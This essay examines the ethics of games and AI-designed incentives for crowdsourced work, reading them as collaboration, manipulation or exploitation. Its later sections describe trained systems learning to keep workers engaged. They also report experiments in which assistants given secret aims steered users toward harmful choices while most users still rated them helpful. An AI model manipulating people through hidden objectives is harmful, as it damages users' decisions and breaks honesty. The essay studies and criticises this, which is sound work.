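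Petrides and colleagues conclude that humanity is still the greatest untapped potential for science. But a few of the winning solutions in their own results came entirely from scripts and automated tools, which is some reason for caution. Where software can do the whole job, the only justification for asking people to do it is that they enjoy it.

Foldit gives players credit as well as points. According to the Advanced Light Source, an American X-ray laboratory, the author list of a 2019 paper in *Nature* on the designed proteins names several players alongside the professional scientists, followed by "Foldit Players" as a group. On the game's forum, the research team promised that everyone who filled in a form would be an author of a forthcoming paper as part of the players' group. The database of corrected structures also shows players' names beside their work if they agree. A researcher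 would recognise this as the normal way to treat a collaborator.

Other projects require less skill. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers classify galaxies, and their work had led to 48 publications by 2014, according to *Ten simple rules to create a serious game*. In Eyewire, players colour in nerve cells in microscope images of the retina. *Changing the rules of the game* (MacLean, 2013) expresses the collaboration view when it describes such projects as using the labour of "people who enjoy doing the thing you want to be done".

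### Borderlands Science

These games mostly attract people who already like science. Borderlands Science reached many more people by putting its puzzles inside *Borderlands 3*, a commercial shooting game. It opened in April 2020 as an optional arcade machine in a virtual laboratory. *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game* (Sarrazin-Gendron, Ghasemloo Gheidari and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 4 million people have solved more than 135 million puzzles there.

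The puzzles help biologists work out how different gut bacteria are related. To do this, biologists line up the bacteria's genetic sequences, inserting gaps so that corresponding letters fall in the same column. In the game, each letter is a coloured brick. Players insert a limited number of gap bricks to match the other bricks to a guide at the side of the screen.

Software sets part of the incentive. A simple AI player, which always takes the move that looks best at the time, tries each puzzle. How easily it improves the alignment determines how many gaps people may use. The AI player also sets the score people must beat to reach the next puzzle, a target Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues wanted to enforce minimum effort. This is a small step towards an AI-designed game, though people chose the task, wrote the rules and decided what the target was for.

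The design held people's attention. About 90% of those who visited the machine finished a ten-minute tutorial and at least one real puzzle, compared with an engagement rate of around 10% for Phylo, an earlier game with a similar task. Half of the players completed 12 or more puzzles, while half of Phylo's completed two or fewer. The family trees that the researchers built from the players' solutions also came closer to a trusted reference tree than those from three standard alignment programs.

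This took a great deal of human effort. A few hundred Phylo puzzles can improve a small alignment, whereas Borderlands Science combined millions, because more enjoyable puzzles are usually less informative. The researchers also excluded about two-thirds of the solutions because they were too far from the best score or from what other players had done. This would look wasteful if the players had been employees. It matters much less to someone who defends the games as collaboration, because the players were there to enjoy themselves and presumably did so whether or not the researchers kept their answers.

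### From good games to AI designers

The general argument is that a new option can't leave someone who chooses well worse off, because it can't lower the value of the best option they already have. Suppose a person could spend the evening on solitaire, which is worth 4 to them, or on a novel, which is worth 6. A new game worth 5 makes no difference, because they will still read the novel. A game worth 7 leaves them better off by 1. Anderson and colleagues' model of badges gives the same result for the same reason.

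The arithmetic depends on a few conditions. People must judge the new option correctly, since someone who expects 7 from the game and gets 3 would have been better off with the novel. The offer must also leave the old options unchanged. The platform's points in the earlier example failed this condition because they attached a penalty to writing the report, and a compulsory test such as reCAPTCHA fails it too. Third parties can lose even when every player gains. If a free game supplies a company's labels, someone who used to label pictures for money may lose that work.

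Defenders then point to what participants receive. Players may get fun, as in the ESP Game, or a share in a discovery, as in Foldit. Paid workers get money and, many defenders would add, the freedom to choose their hours. The best evidence that players value these games is that they return voluntarily.

Other people benefit too. Better labels help anyone who searches for a picture, and von Ahn and Dabbish also hoped that screen-reading programs would read them aloud to blind people. Foldit's corrected structures are free for any biologist to use. A game that only passed the time would be just as fun for its players but wouldn't help anyone else, so a defender can argue that the purpose makes the game better without making the players worse off.

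Defenders also argue that large projects need incentives, so the choice is between good and bad ones. Nobody could line up a million genetic sequences by hand, and millions of strangers need some signal of which moves help. It is less clear that they also need rewards. Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues mention Stardust@home, in which volunteers search images for traces of interstellar dust, as a project with no game elements. Incentives may be necessary to attract millions of people who came to play a shooting game, but not for every shared task.

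Only the last step, that a program might find incentives that suit people better than a human manager would, is specifically about AI. Human designers often fail at this. Star reports that CityLights, a game for checking descriptions of songs, attracted only 78 players, and suggests that it was not much fun. Von Ahn told Sohn that there was "no formula" for fun. He improved his games by observing how long people played, what they said and which games they chose again.

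A program could run this process for each player and try far more variations than a person could. Lieder's optimal points, which helped more people finish tasks they had been putting off, suggest that calculated incentives can serve the people who receive them. But a program would need a measure of success, and playing time is the easiest to collect. Von Ahn also listened to his players, which a program that maximised only playing time would not do. This step remains a plausible hope, because no experiment with these games has compared AI and human designers by asking players later whether the games were worth their time.

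### Grant's three standards

Ruth Grant's *Strings Attached* is a useful test for this argument because she does not object to incentives in general, but does not think free agreement is enough to justify them. In a CFA Institute interview, *Untangling the Ethics of Incentives* (2012), she points out that bribery is voluntary too. Her three standards are purpose, voluntariness and effect on character.

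Grant's example of a bad purpose is plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence. The defendant is free to refuse, and both sides gain. But courts exist to establish the truth and impose the punishment a person deserves. In her view the bargain defeats both aims, because either an innocent person pleads guilty or a guilty one gets a lighter sentence than they deserve. If she is right, an offer can be wrong even if it adds an option and benefits everyone who accepts it.

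Research on proteins and gut bacteria easily meets this standard, but other uses of the same method might not. Von Ahn and Dabbish suggested that players could watch security cameras and report illegal activity. Such a game could be just as voluntary and entertaining as the ESP Game, and some people would welcome it. But the players' enjoyment would not settle whether they should be doing this work. The people on camera never agreed to be part of a game, and awarding points for reports could encourage false accusations.

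Grant thinks voluntariness is seldom the main problem with incentives. She sees nothing wrong with offering money to people who need it, but would look at what they have to do for it. In *Ethics in Human Subjects Research* (2004), Grant and Jeremy Sugarman found payments to research volunteers mostly innocuous. They made exceptions for cases where the volunteer depends on the researcher, the risks are particularly high, the research is degrading, or the volunteer has a strong or principled aversion that only a large payment can overcome. None of these normally applies to someone guessing words with a stranger, but dependence could easily apply to a driver who relies on one company for a living.

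Grant is chiefly concerned with character, since she believes incentives lead people to ask only what they will get out of something. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview, she notes that offering money for blood can reduce the number of people willing to donate, because it conflicts with their generosity. Points might likewise weaken the motive that makes a game a collaboration. The ESP Game's players mostly had no wish to label pictures, so the points had little to displace. Foldit's players often do care about the science, which makes Foldit the better collaboration but also means its points could weaken that interest. According to the Cato Institute review, Grant makes a similar distinction about schools, where paying pupils can crowd out a love of learning but might also awaken an interest in those who have none.

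Foldit's defenders can reasonably reply that its score works partly as information. It estimates how sound a structure is, which is what a player who cares about proteins wants to know. A runner can likewise check a stopwatch and still care about running. Players also devise their own strategies and receive credit by name. Grant recommends motivating people in ways that show respect and develop their judgement, and Foldit does this better than many workplaces.

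Grant defines incentives narrowly, excluding an action's natural results. A defender of the ESP Game could argue that the game itself is therefore not an incentive, because the fun is a natural result of playing, as the taste of food is of eating. This argument works for the guessing but less well for the ranks, which the designers could have removed without changing the game.

Neither reply shows that players' motives survive. Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues say the most common response they received from players was enthusiasm and curiosity about science, but they did not measure it, and players who write to researchers are unlikely to be typical.

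### Games, paid tasks and hiring agents

The collaboration view fits the game better than the other two ways to get photographs labelled, particularly if the game explains its purpose, as Borderlands Science does in a video before play begins. People can ignore the game without losing anything, few depend on it, and they can judge for themselves whether they are having fun.

A program that sets pay is harder to defend as collaboration. A bonus added to a stable rate gives people a new option, but a program that keeps revising the rate replaces the terms they were already working under, and the new terms can be worse. In Hu and colleagues' program, for instance, the variable part of the payment can be a deduction.

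An AI agent that offers eight dollars for a photograph of a station entrance adds an option, and the job might not have existed otherwise. The worker knows the pay and roughly how long the task will take. But they may not be able to find out whether the picture is for a wheelchair user's guide or for someone planning a burglary, and without knowing that, they cannot apply Grant's first standard.

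## The view that they are manipulation

Critics who call these incentives manipulative can accept most of the case for collaboration, including that players enjoy themselves, that the labels are useful and that nobody has to take part. They object to how the incentive gets its result. Someone who works for another hour because the pay is worth it has made a decision, but critics would say that a program has steered them if they keep working because it has learned when they find it hard to stop.

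Philosophers generally distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Even something as simple as a counter on a screen is manipulative under some definitions but not others.

### A streak counter

Suppose a woman labels photographs of pavements at home, for a few cents each, and plans to stop at ten in the evening. A counter shows how many she has labelled without a break, and she earns a badge whenever it reaches a milestone. A program chooses the milestones. Its owner has set it to maximise the number of labels, and it has learned from past records that people rarely leave when a milestone is close. So around the time she usually stops, it keeps the next one about ten minutes away. At ten o'clock she is 30 pictures short of a badge. She earns it, sees that another is close, and stops at eleven, with an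 extra hour's pay at the normal rate.

She can see the counter, the milestones and the badges all evening, but she doesn't know how the program chooses the milestones.

The case is invented, but Uber has reportedly used similar methods. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes reports that drivers who tried to log off might see a message saying they were $10 away from making $330, an arbitrary target. The app also showed hours and earnings in game-like formats. It lined up the next ride before the current one ended, so refusing took slightly more effort than carrying on. Drivers could later switch this queue off, but it came back on after breaks.

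### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. They contrast it with persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's ability to decide, and they count ordinary incentives as persuasion. In their example, a car dealership manager wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that summer evenings bring in more customers, or she can offer overtime pay. Either way, her staff know what she is doing and can refuse. If she threatens their jobs instead, she is coercing them, because she leaves them no acceptable alternative. Even then, they understand the situation and make the choice themselves. A manipulator takes some control over the choice by secretly exploiting a person's weakness. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, also from 2019, describes the online version as covert influence that works by "targeting and exploiting" people's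 "decision-making vulnerabilities".

On this account, an open offer of eight dollars for a photograph is persuasion. The streak counter is harder to classify because only part of it is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, quotes a test from Susser and his co-authors, which requires that people be unaware of the influence and unable to discover it easily if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision. The woman could watch the counter for months without discovering that the milestones follow her bedtime. The program also exploits a known weakness, people's tendency to push on towards a nearly complete goal. Her case therefore looks like manipulation.

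If the app explained the rule next to the counter, the same milestones would no longer count as manipulation on this view, even if she stayed up just as late.

### Careless influence

Klenk thinks manipulation can be completely open, and borrows examples from other philosophers in which the manipulator hides nothing. In one, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, someone competing for a promotion drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse.

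He also objects that, on the hidden-influence account, an influence stops being manipulation once its target sees through it, so whether a salesman manipulates a customer depends on how alert the customer is. The account would also suggest that victims have a duty to spot the trick. Policymakers might then find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators.

Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates another person if they use a method to get that person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. The manipulator may know that good reasons exist and even care about them, but would have chosen the same method if it revealed none.

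The owner of the streak counter fits this description. The woman may have a good reason to keep working, such as a bill to pay, but the program chose the milestones because they keep people working, whether or not the milestones point to such a reason. Publishing the rule would not change how the program chose them. The optimal points that Lieder and colleagues calculated for to-do lists do not fit the description, because the researchers designed them to show people which task was best for them in the long run.

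This definition is broad. A program that maximises labels will use an honest, informative message if that works best, but only for that reason. Its owner may therefore count as careless even when the message is helpful. Klenk can accept this more easily than most because he does not treat "manipulative" as a moral verdict. He suspects that careless influence is often permissible, for example when parents deal with young children. His account classes the streak counter as manipulative but leaves open whether the owner has done anything wrong.

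### Faulty mental states and missing reflection

The philosopher Robert Noggle's account of manipulation focuses on what goes wrong in the target's mind. Kim and Werbach (2016), in *More than just a game*, summarise his 1996 definition as, roughly, an attempt to make someone's decision-making fall short of the norms that should govern it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, borrow the idea that manipulation puts a person in a "faulty mental state" from his more recent work. A false belief is a clear example, and giving something far more weight than it deserves could be another.

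The woman believes nothing false about the counter, but at ten o'clock the last 30 pictures may seem more important to her than they are. If so, the counter has produced a faulty mental state. Explaining the rule would help only if it corrected that fault, and it might not. Klenk describes a marketing expert who had not planned to have children. As she approaches thirty, she begins to see advertisements for baby products. She recognises them as targeted marketing but still begins to doubt her plans. Another worker might like collecting badges, know how much sleep is lost to it and think the badges worth the loss. It is hard to find a faulty mental state in that case, although the program treated both workers alike.

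This account needs a standard for how much a badge should matter. Reasonable people can disagree about what it should be, and an operator has an interest in setting it high.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined manipulation in 2016 as a matter of degree. As Klenk reports it, an influence is more manipulative the less it engages someone's ability to reflect and deliberate. An app that shows a milestone just as a user is about to leave does little to encourage reflection. It would be less manipulative if it reminded her at ten o'clock that she had planned to stop. Klenk replies that many influences bypass deliberation without being manipulative, since people often have good reasons to feel or act without reflecting.

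| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | Is the counter manipulative if its rule is secret? | What if the app explains the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | It is hidden and exploits a weakness | Yes | No |
| Noggle | It aims to produce a fault in someone's thinking or feeling | Yes, if it works by making her overvalue the badge | Yes, if it still works that way |
| Klenk | Whoever uses it disregards whether it reveals reasons | Yes | Yes, if the owner still chooses milestones only for their effect |
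| Sunstein (2016) | It does too little to engage reflection | To a considerable degree | Less so |

The accounts differ most over whether disclosure is enough. An operator could answer the hidden-influence objection by publishing a paragraph about its milestones. It would have to change how it chooses them to answer Klenk, and Noggle's objection would require it to find out how they affect people's judgement.

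### Addiction and distraction in gamified work

Kim and Werbach apply these ideas to gamification in business. They also consider the charges that it exploits people, harms them or damages their character, but treat manipulation as a separate question. They reject the claim that gamification is always wrong and try to identify the features that make a particular system manipulative.

Kim and Werbach begin with the business ethicist Alan Strudler's definition, under which one person manipulates another by intentionally bringing about a chain of events that has the desired effect only because the other person is unaware of it. By this definition, a company manipulates its workers if it hides the goals of a game because they would refuse to play if they knew them. Kim and Werbach ask whether it matters if the people who label pictures in the ESP Game are helping an academic project, a commercial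 search engine or a pornography website. They suggest that operators should disclose as much as they can without undermining an otherwise legitimate activity, but admit that this leaves practical questions unanswered.

The word "only" makes Strudler's test stricter than the hidden-influence account, and also makes it possible to apply by experiment. The streak counter's owner could explain the rule to a randomly chosen half of the workers. If those workers began to stop on time while the others worked late, the counter's effect had depended on secrecy. If both groups stayed equally late, the counter would not be manipulative in Strudler's sense, though it might still be in Noggle's or Klenk's.

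Kim and Werbach also consider manipulation without deception. Gamification often draws on behaviourist psychology, in which people learn to associate an action with a reward without thinking about it. Kim and Werbach do not think this is enough to make gamification manipulative, because a teacher who motivates students with good grades would then be manipulating them too. It must also inhibit rational self-reflection and so undermine a person's autonomy without justification. They discuss two ways this can happen.

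One is addiction, in which a person's self-control is impaired. Some gamified systems use variable rewards to keep people going, as slot machines do. Kim and Werbach hold operators responsible if they promote compulsive behaviour deliberately or negligently, or if they notice it and do nothing. An operator that never intended to keep anyone up late would still have to respond once it saw from its records that workers were struggling to stop.

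The other is distraction. A game can keep someone from noticing how much time they spend on it even if it isn't compulsive. Kim and Werbach's example is Cow Clicker, which the game designer Ian Bogost made to satirise such games. Players clicked on a picture of a cow, waited several hours and clicked again, only for virtual rewards. More than 50,000 people played, and one of them clicked over 100,000 times.

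Kim and Werbach offer a rule of thumb for both cases. If a player would conclude on reflection that the time would have been better spent on something else, there is good initial reason to think the operator has crossed the line. The owner of the streak counter could apply this by asking workers the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed.

The rule is practical, but it catches some innocent cases, such as evenings people regret spending on a dull novel whose author manipulated nobody. It can also miss serious cases, because someone who has come to care about the streak for its own sake, which is known as value capture, may regret nothing. Kim and Werbach recognise a similar problem in a footnote, where they reject the idea that people act autonomously whenever they approve of their own desires, because a manipulator could have shaped the approval too.

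Operators may also mistake a warning sign for success. Kim and Werbach quote an earlier book, co-written by Werbach, that describes how Microsoft made a game of checking its software. About 45,000 participants reviewed more than half a million Windows 7 dialog boxes and reported 6,700 bugs. The book presents the project as a triumph and notes that many participants found it enjoyable and even "addicting". People often use that word loosely, but an employer that took Kim and Werbach's test seriously would want to know what the participants meant by it.

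### "Exploitationware"

Bogost criticises gamification more broadly, and in 2011 he proposed renaming it "exploitationware". In a passage that Kim and Werbach quote, he argues that its purpose is to "replace real incentives with fictional ones". In his view, organisations ask people for loyalty but give them counterfeit rewards that cost the organisation nothing and have no value.

The name suggests exploitation, but the word "counterfeit" also suggests manipulation. A forged banknote works because someone takes it for a real one, and a badge might work in a similar way if workers mistake it for genuine recognition or wrongly expect it to count towards promotion. An employer that encouraged either belief would be deceiving them.

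Kim and Werbach reply that critics such as Bogost generalise too quickly. An employer that uses a public ranking to shame slow workers differs greatly from researchers who invite volunteers to solve scientific puzzles, or a company that sells a weight-loss app. Kim and Werbach also point out that Bogost does not fully develop the argument behind his charge. Points are not counterfeit if everyone knows they are only points. Foldit's score, for instance, gives players information they want about their proteins.

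### Games are open about being games

Defenders of gamification make a more general reply to the charge of manipulation, which is that players know they are playing a game and can see the points. Poker players know that their opponents will bluff, and would find the game pointless without bluffing. People who start a labelling game also know that its designer wants to hold their attention, much as readers know that a novelist wants them to keep reading.

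This is a good answer for a game that people seek out and can leave. It is weaker at work, where the game often comes with the job. Kim and Werbach note that casino patrons know they are entering a seductive place, even if they underestimate its pull, while people whose work has been gamified may not realise it. A call-centre agent who earns points for each call is doing the job while playing, and poor results may have consequences there.

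People can also see the points they earn without seeing how a program awards them. Players in Dezfouli and colleagues' two-squares game saw every reward they earned, and the program still steered them. The woman with the streak counter is in a similar position. Openness would be a much stronger defence if it covered the rule for choosing milestones and the owner's purpose in setting that rule.

### When the influence comes from a trained system

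The older accounts assume a manipulator with a purpose, such as a salesman or a jealous colleague, but the owner of the streak counter may never have thought about anyone's bedtime. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses cases like this, where a system influences people in ways its designers did not intend. It describes four axes on which to examine a system (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and does not settle on one definition.

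The incentive here is the system's, not the worker's, and it exists if influencing people would increase the system's reward in training. Researchers can find it by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. In the streak counter's case, an arrow runs from the position of the milestone to the woman's reluctance to stop, another from her reluctance to the number of labels, and a third from the labels to the program's reward. Because her state of mind lies on this path, the program has an incentive to change it. If the owner rewarded only the accuracy of each label, keeping her up late would bring the program no obvious gain.

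In Carroll and colleagues' sense, a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not require consciousness. Under one proposal they review, a system intends an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own model of the world and objective.

A trained system can have an incentive to manipulate people without intending to. The incentive comes from how people set up the training, so it exists before the system has learned anything. Intent depends on what the system has learned, and it may never learn to exploit the opportunity. It may have too little data or training, be unable to represent the pattern, or settle on a strategy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

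On its first day, for example, the milestone program might choose positions at random. It already has an incentive to keep people up late, but a milestone that appears just after ten is there by chance. After thousands of evenings, the program might consistently place milestones near each worker's stopping time. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts when the effects of its actions change. An auditor could look at workers who had started going to bed earlier. If their milestones also moved earlier, in a way that kept them working, this would be evidence of intent.

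The system's time horizon also matters. A system cannot make someone addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over months could gradually change their habits. Carroll and colleagues note that some platforms have considered long-term measures of success partly to discourage clickbait, yet such measures give a system more room for slow manipulation that is harder to detect.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of what the system is trying to change. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. The claim about coercion seems wrong for the streak counter. The woman might learn the rule, resent it and still find herself working at eleven. She would still have the option of going to bed, so "coercion" is too strong. Klenk's idea of open manipulation describes her position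 better.

Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The woman gained an hour's pay and lost an hour of her evening, but the right comparison could be an app with fixed milestones, an app with none, or a different job. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how much they want to use a service, and afterwards whether they approve of how it has changed them. The labelling app could ask workers when they want to stop and give the program no reward for labels after that time. This would remove most of its incentive to keep them up, whether or not it could intend to do so. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for safety even when a system behaves unpredictably.

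### Experiments on assistants with hidden aims

The most direct experiments on AI manipulation involve conversation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The neutral version was designed to help the user. A manipulative version was given the secret aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and was told it would earn 100 points for success, 50 if the user chose another harmful option and none if the user chose the best one. The third version had the same aim and scoring, plus a list of established psychological tactics such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

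Each participant considered three hypothetical situations. About half chose products: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might exceed the user's budget, carry recurring fees or not exist. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the assistant for at least ten turns.

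Sabour and colleagues counted how often people moved from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. They also counted how often people's choices improved.

| Decisions | Assistant | Harmful shift | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Purchases | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Purchases | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
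| Emotional problems | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional problems | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

For harmful shifts, the difference between each manipulative assistant and the neutral one had an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.64 to 0.68. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The purchase figures in the paper's abstract (62.3% with a hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral assistant) differ slightly from those in the table, but the abstract's effect size matches the table's figures.

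The list of tactics did not increase the rate of harmful shifts, so an operator would not need expertise in psychology to produce them. Most people also found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchasing tasks, 86.8% of those who talked to the version with only a hidden aim said so, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although nobody had asked them directly about motives. A company that relies on satisfaction ratings could therefore miss this kind of manipulation.

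The choices were hypothetical, and participants lost nothing by choosing badly. The researchers had instructed the assistants to mislead people, so the experiment does not show how often an assistant would develop that aim without being told to.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a much larger set of studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. The researchers told participants they could spend or invest part of a real bonus, for example by donating it to a campaign group. People who talked to the model about investments were more likely to stake bonus money than people who read one-sided information cards. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden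 goal. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally. Counting manipulative cues is therefore a poor way to estimate how much influence a system has.

Neither study tested points or pay. A conversational assistant can invent a fact, dismiss a worry or explain away a high price, while a streak counter only displays a number. The assistants also influenced people partly because people trust advice, and a worker may not trust a badge in that way. We therefore cannot use these percentages to estimate how many people a streak counter would keep at work. They may even understate the risk in one respect, because each conversation happened once and a counter can influence the same person every night.

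The results are more relevant when points serve as advice. Someone who uses a to-do list that awards the most points to the best task is, in effect, asking a program what to do next. If the program secretly calculates the points from a platform's values, the user is in much the same position as Sabour and colleagues' participants. The results are less relevant to pay, because a bonus gives people a real reason to act, whatever the operator's motives. But a display that exaggerates how much a driver is likely to earn would be misleading advice about pay.

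Telling people that they are dealing with AI would not solve this problem. In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) about an experiment on biased AI investment advice, the economist Fabian Herweg argues that the system's built-in objectives and the economic interests behind it are what matter. For the streak counter, the label "we choose these milestones to keep you working" would be much more useful than "AI sets these milestones".

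### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are not legally binding, the ban applies only if all these conditions are met.

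Unlike the philosophical accounts, the law requires harm. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation, which fails to respect a person's reasoning, from any harm in the outcome, and note that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A design can therefore be manipulative according to every account in the table above and still be legal.

Most of the incentives described so far would probably pass. The ESP Game's points and Stack Overflow's badges follow fixed rules that people wrote, so they probably don't involve an AI system, and neither seems likely to cause significant harm. DiDi uses a learning program to set bonuses, but a driver who sees an extra payment can still make an informed decision about whether to accept the trip.

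The streak counter is a borderline case. Its hidden rule might count as a manipulative technique, and the words "or effect" mean that the owner need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour. Months of lost sleep might be significant harm, though one late night hardly is. The case would be stronger if the same program kept exhausted drivers on the road, because the Act also covers harm to other people, such as passengers and pedestrians.

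The designs most likely to meet the test combine personal data, concealment and a serious loss. One example would be a paid-task app that detected compulsive users and timed unpredictable rewards to stop them leaving, until they neglected their health or their other work. Another would be an app that claimed its points guided users towards their own goals while secretly steering them into expensive debt. The guidelines give a similar example under Article 5(1)(b), which separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. In that example, a game analyses each child's behaviour and uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

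This test is harder to apply to small harms to many people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that low levels of harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. If a counter led a million workers to sleep fifteen minutes less a night, it might not significantly harm any one of them. The Act mentions harm to a "group of persons", but it is unclear whether a regulator could add up the lost minutes and call the total significant.

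## The view that they are exploitation

A firm can take unfair advantage of people without hiding anything or getting anyone hooked. A labelling game could explain its rules and let everyone stop on time, and still be criticised over who ends up with the money. Critics often mix this complaint with the charge of manipulation, partly because "exploit" covers both. Jacobin's *Gamification Is Exploitation* (2023) objects that gamification exploits the "habit-forming and addictive mechanisms of our minds", which is close to the manipulation view.

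### How a deal that helps someone can wrong them

Some exploitation harms people, as slavery does. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer was more interested in deals that both sides agree to and gain from. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2005), he gives the example of a hardware store that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after an unexpected blizzard. A customer who badly needs a shovel buys one and is better off than she would be without it. If the store exploits her, it does so by charging her too much.

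Wertheimer suggests judging what is too much by asking what each side would have gained in a competitive market where people were well informed. Kim and Werbach illustrate this with a case in which the master of a ship in danger asked a nearby ship for help, and the other master said he would help only if paid £1,000. If several ships had been close by, one would probably have done it for far less. In Wertheimer's view, desperation alone does not make a deal exploitative. A surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation does nothing wrong, although the patient can hardly refuse.

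This account is puzzling because if the store's owner had stayed at home during the blizzard, nobody would have accused him of exploitation, yet the customer would have had no shovel. The underlying thought, which philosophers call the non-worseness claim, is that a deal cannot be morally worse than no deal if the stronger party had a right not to deal, both sides gain and consent, and nobody else suffers. A firm that runs a labelling game could make the same argument, since it had no duty to build the game.

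Wertheimer replies that the owner could have refused to sell the shovel, sold it for $15 or sold it for $30. The customer would rather pay $30 than have no shovel, but she can still complain that he didn't sell it for $15. This shows who loses from the high price, but it doesn't quite explain why it would be wrong to charge $30 if the owner may refuse to sell at all.

The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that one could accept the non-worseness claim and conclude that staying at home is worse than we thought. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* instead rejects the claim and holds that a helpful deal can be wrong even when doing nothing is permissible. For example, nobody has to adopt a dog from a shelter, but anyone who does must feed it properly, even if a half-fed dog is better off than it was before.

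### The Tom Sawyer trick

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer pretends that his chore of whitewashing a fence is a treat, and other boys give him their treasures for a turn with the brush. Gomes (2007) compared von Ahn's ESP Game to this trick in a Wall Street Journal column, *Computer Scientists Pull a Tom Sawyer To Finish Grunt Work*. He wrote, half joking, that elite scientists were tricking web users, possibly including children, into working unpaid for some of the world's richest companies. He added that nothing nefarious was going on. But he noted that Mechanical Turk workers got 10 cents for summarising a film plot and two cents for answering a question about computers, and found it hard to say whether paying next to nothing was worse than paying nothing.

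Von Ahn told Gomes that people were needed only as a stopgap. He thought computers would solve these problems within 20 years, at least for images, though this would take a breakthrough he couldn't begin to describe. He was right about ordinary photographs. But he was responding to the question of whether computer scientists had given up on sparing people from dull work. A short contract doesn't excuse an employer from paying wages, and his forecast likewise doesn't show that the players got a fair deal in the meantime.

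### Work that people enjoy

Scholars of "digital labour" had already made a broader version of the complaint. In *Free Labor*, Terranova (2003) describes unpaid work on the internet as "simultaneously voluntarily given and unwaged, enjoyed and exploited". One of her examples is the internet company America Online (AOL), whose volunteers hosted chat rooms. In 1996 more than 30,000 volunteers helped AOL bring in at least $7 million a month, or about $230 per volunteer. In early 1999 seven volunteers asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether AOL owed them back wages, while thousands of others continued to volunteer.

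Terranova accepts that free labour is not always exploited. Early internet users built communities without pay because they enjoyed the exchange. Her essay shows how much companies gain from such work more clearly than it shows when that gain is unfair, and a company's profit does not prove unfairness.

"Modders", players who alter commercial games and share the results, are a stronger case. Kücklich coined the word "playbour" in *Precarious Playbour* for this mixture of play and labour. Minh Le and some fellow students made Counter-Strike by modifying Half-Life, a shooting game from the company Valve. Valve's licence let modders distribute their work only free of charge, and required them to cover any legal claims arising from it. Valve got a brand it hadn't had to advertise, tested ideas, loyal customers and a pool of trained recruits. Half-Life, bundled with Counter-Strike, was still selling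 at full price after more than five years, while the average game lasted about six months in the shops.

Le eventually got a job at Valve and sold the company his game, but few modders do so well. Kücklich argues that the industry benefits from the belief that modding is only play, because people don't expect wages for playing. The licence matters at least as much, because it stopped modders from selling their work to anyone else. They had only one possible buyer, rather like the ship's master with one rescuer in sight.

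Unpaid work can also affect people who are paid for the same thing. *In Search of the Lost Paycheck* (Ross, 2016) describes a boycott of the Huffington Post, a news site that relied on many unpaid bloggers. Some contributors began the boycott after AOL bought the site for $315 million in 2011, and the Newspaper Guild, a union with 26,000 members, supported it. Where paid journalists lose work to free articles, the non-worseness claim doesn't apply, since it covers only deals that leave outsiders unharmed.

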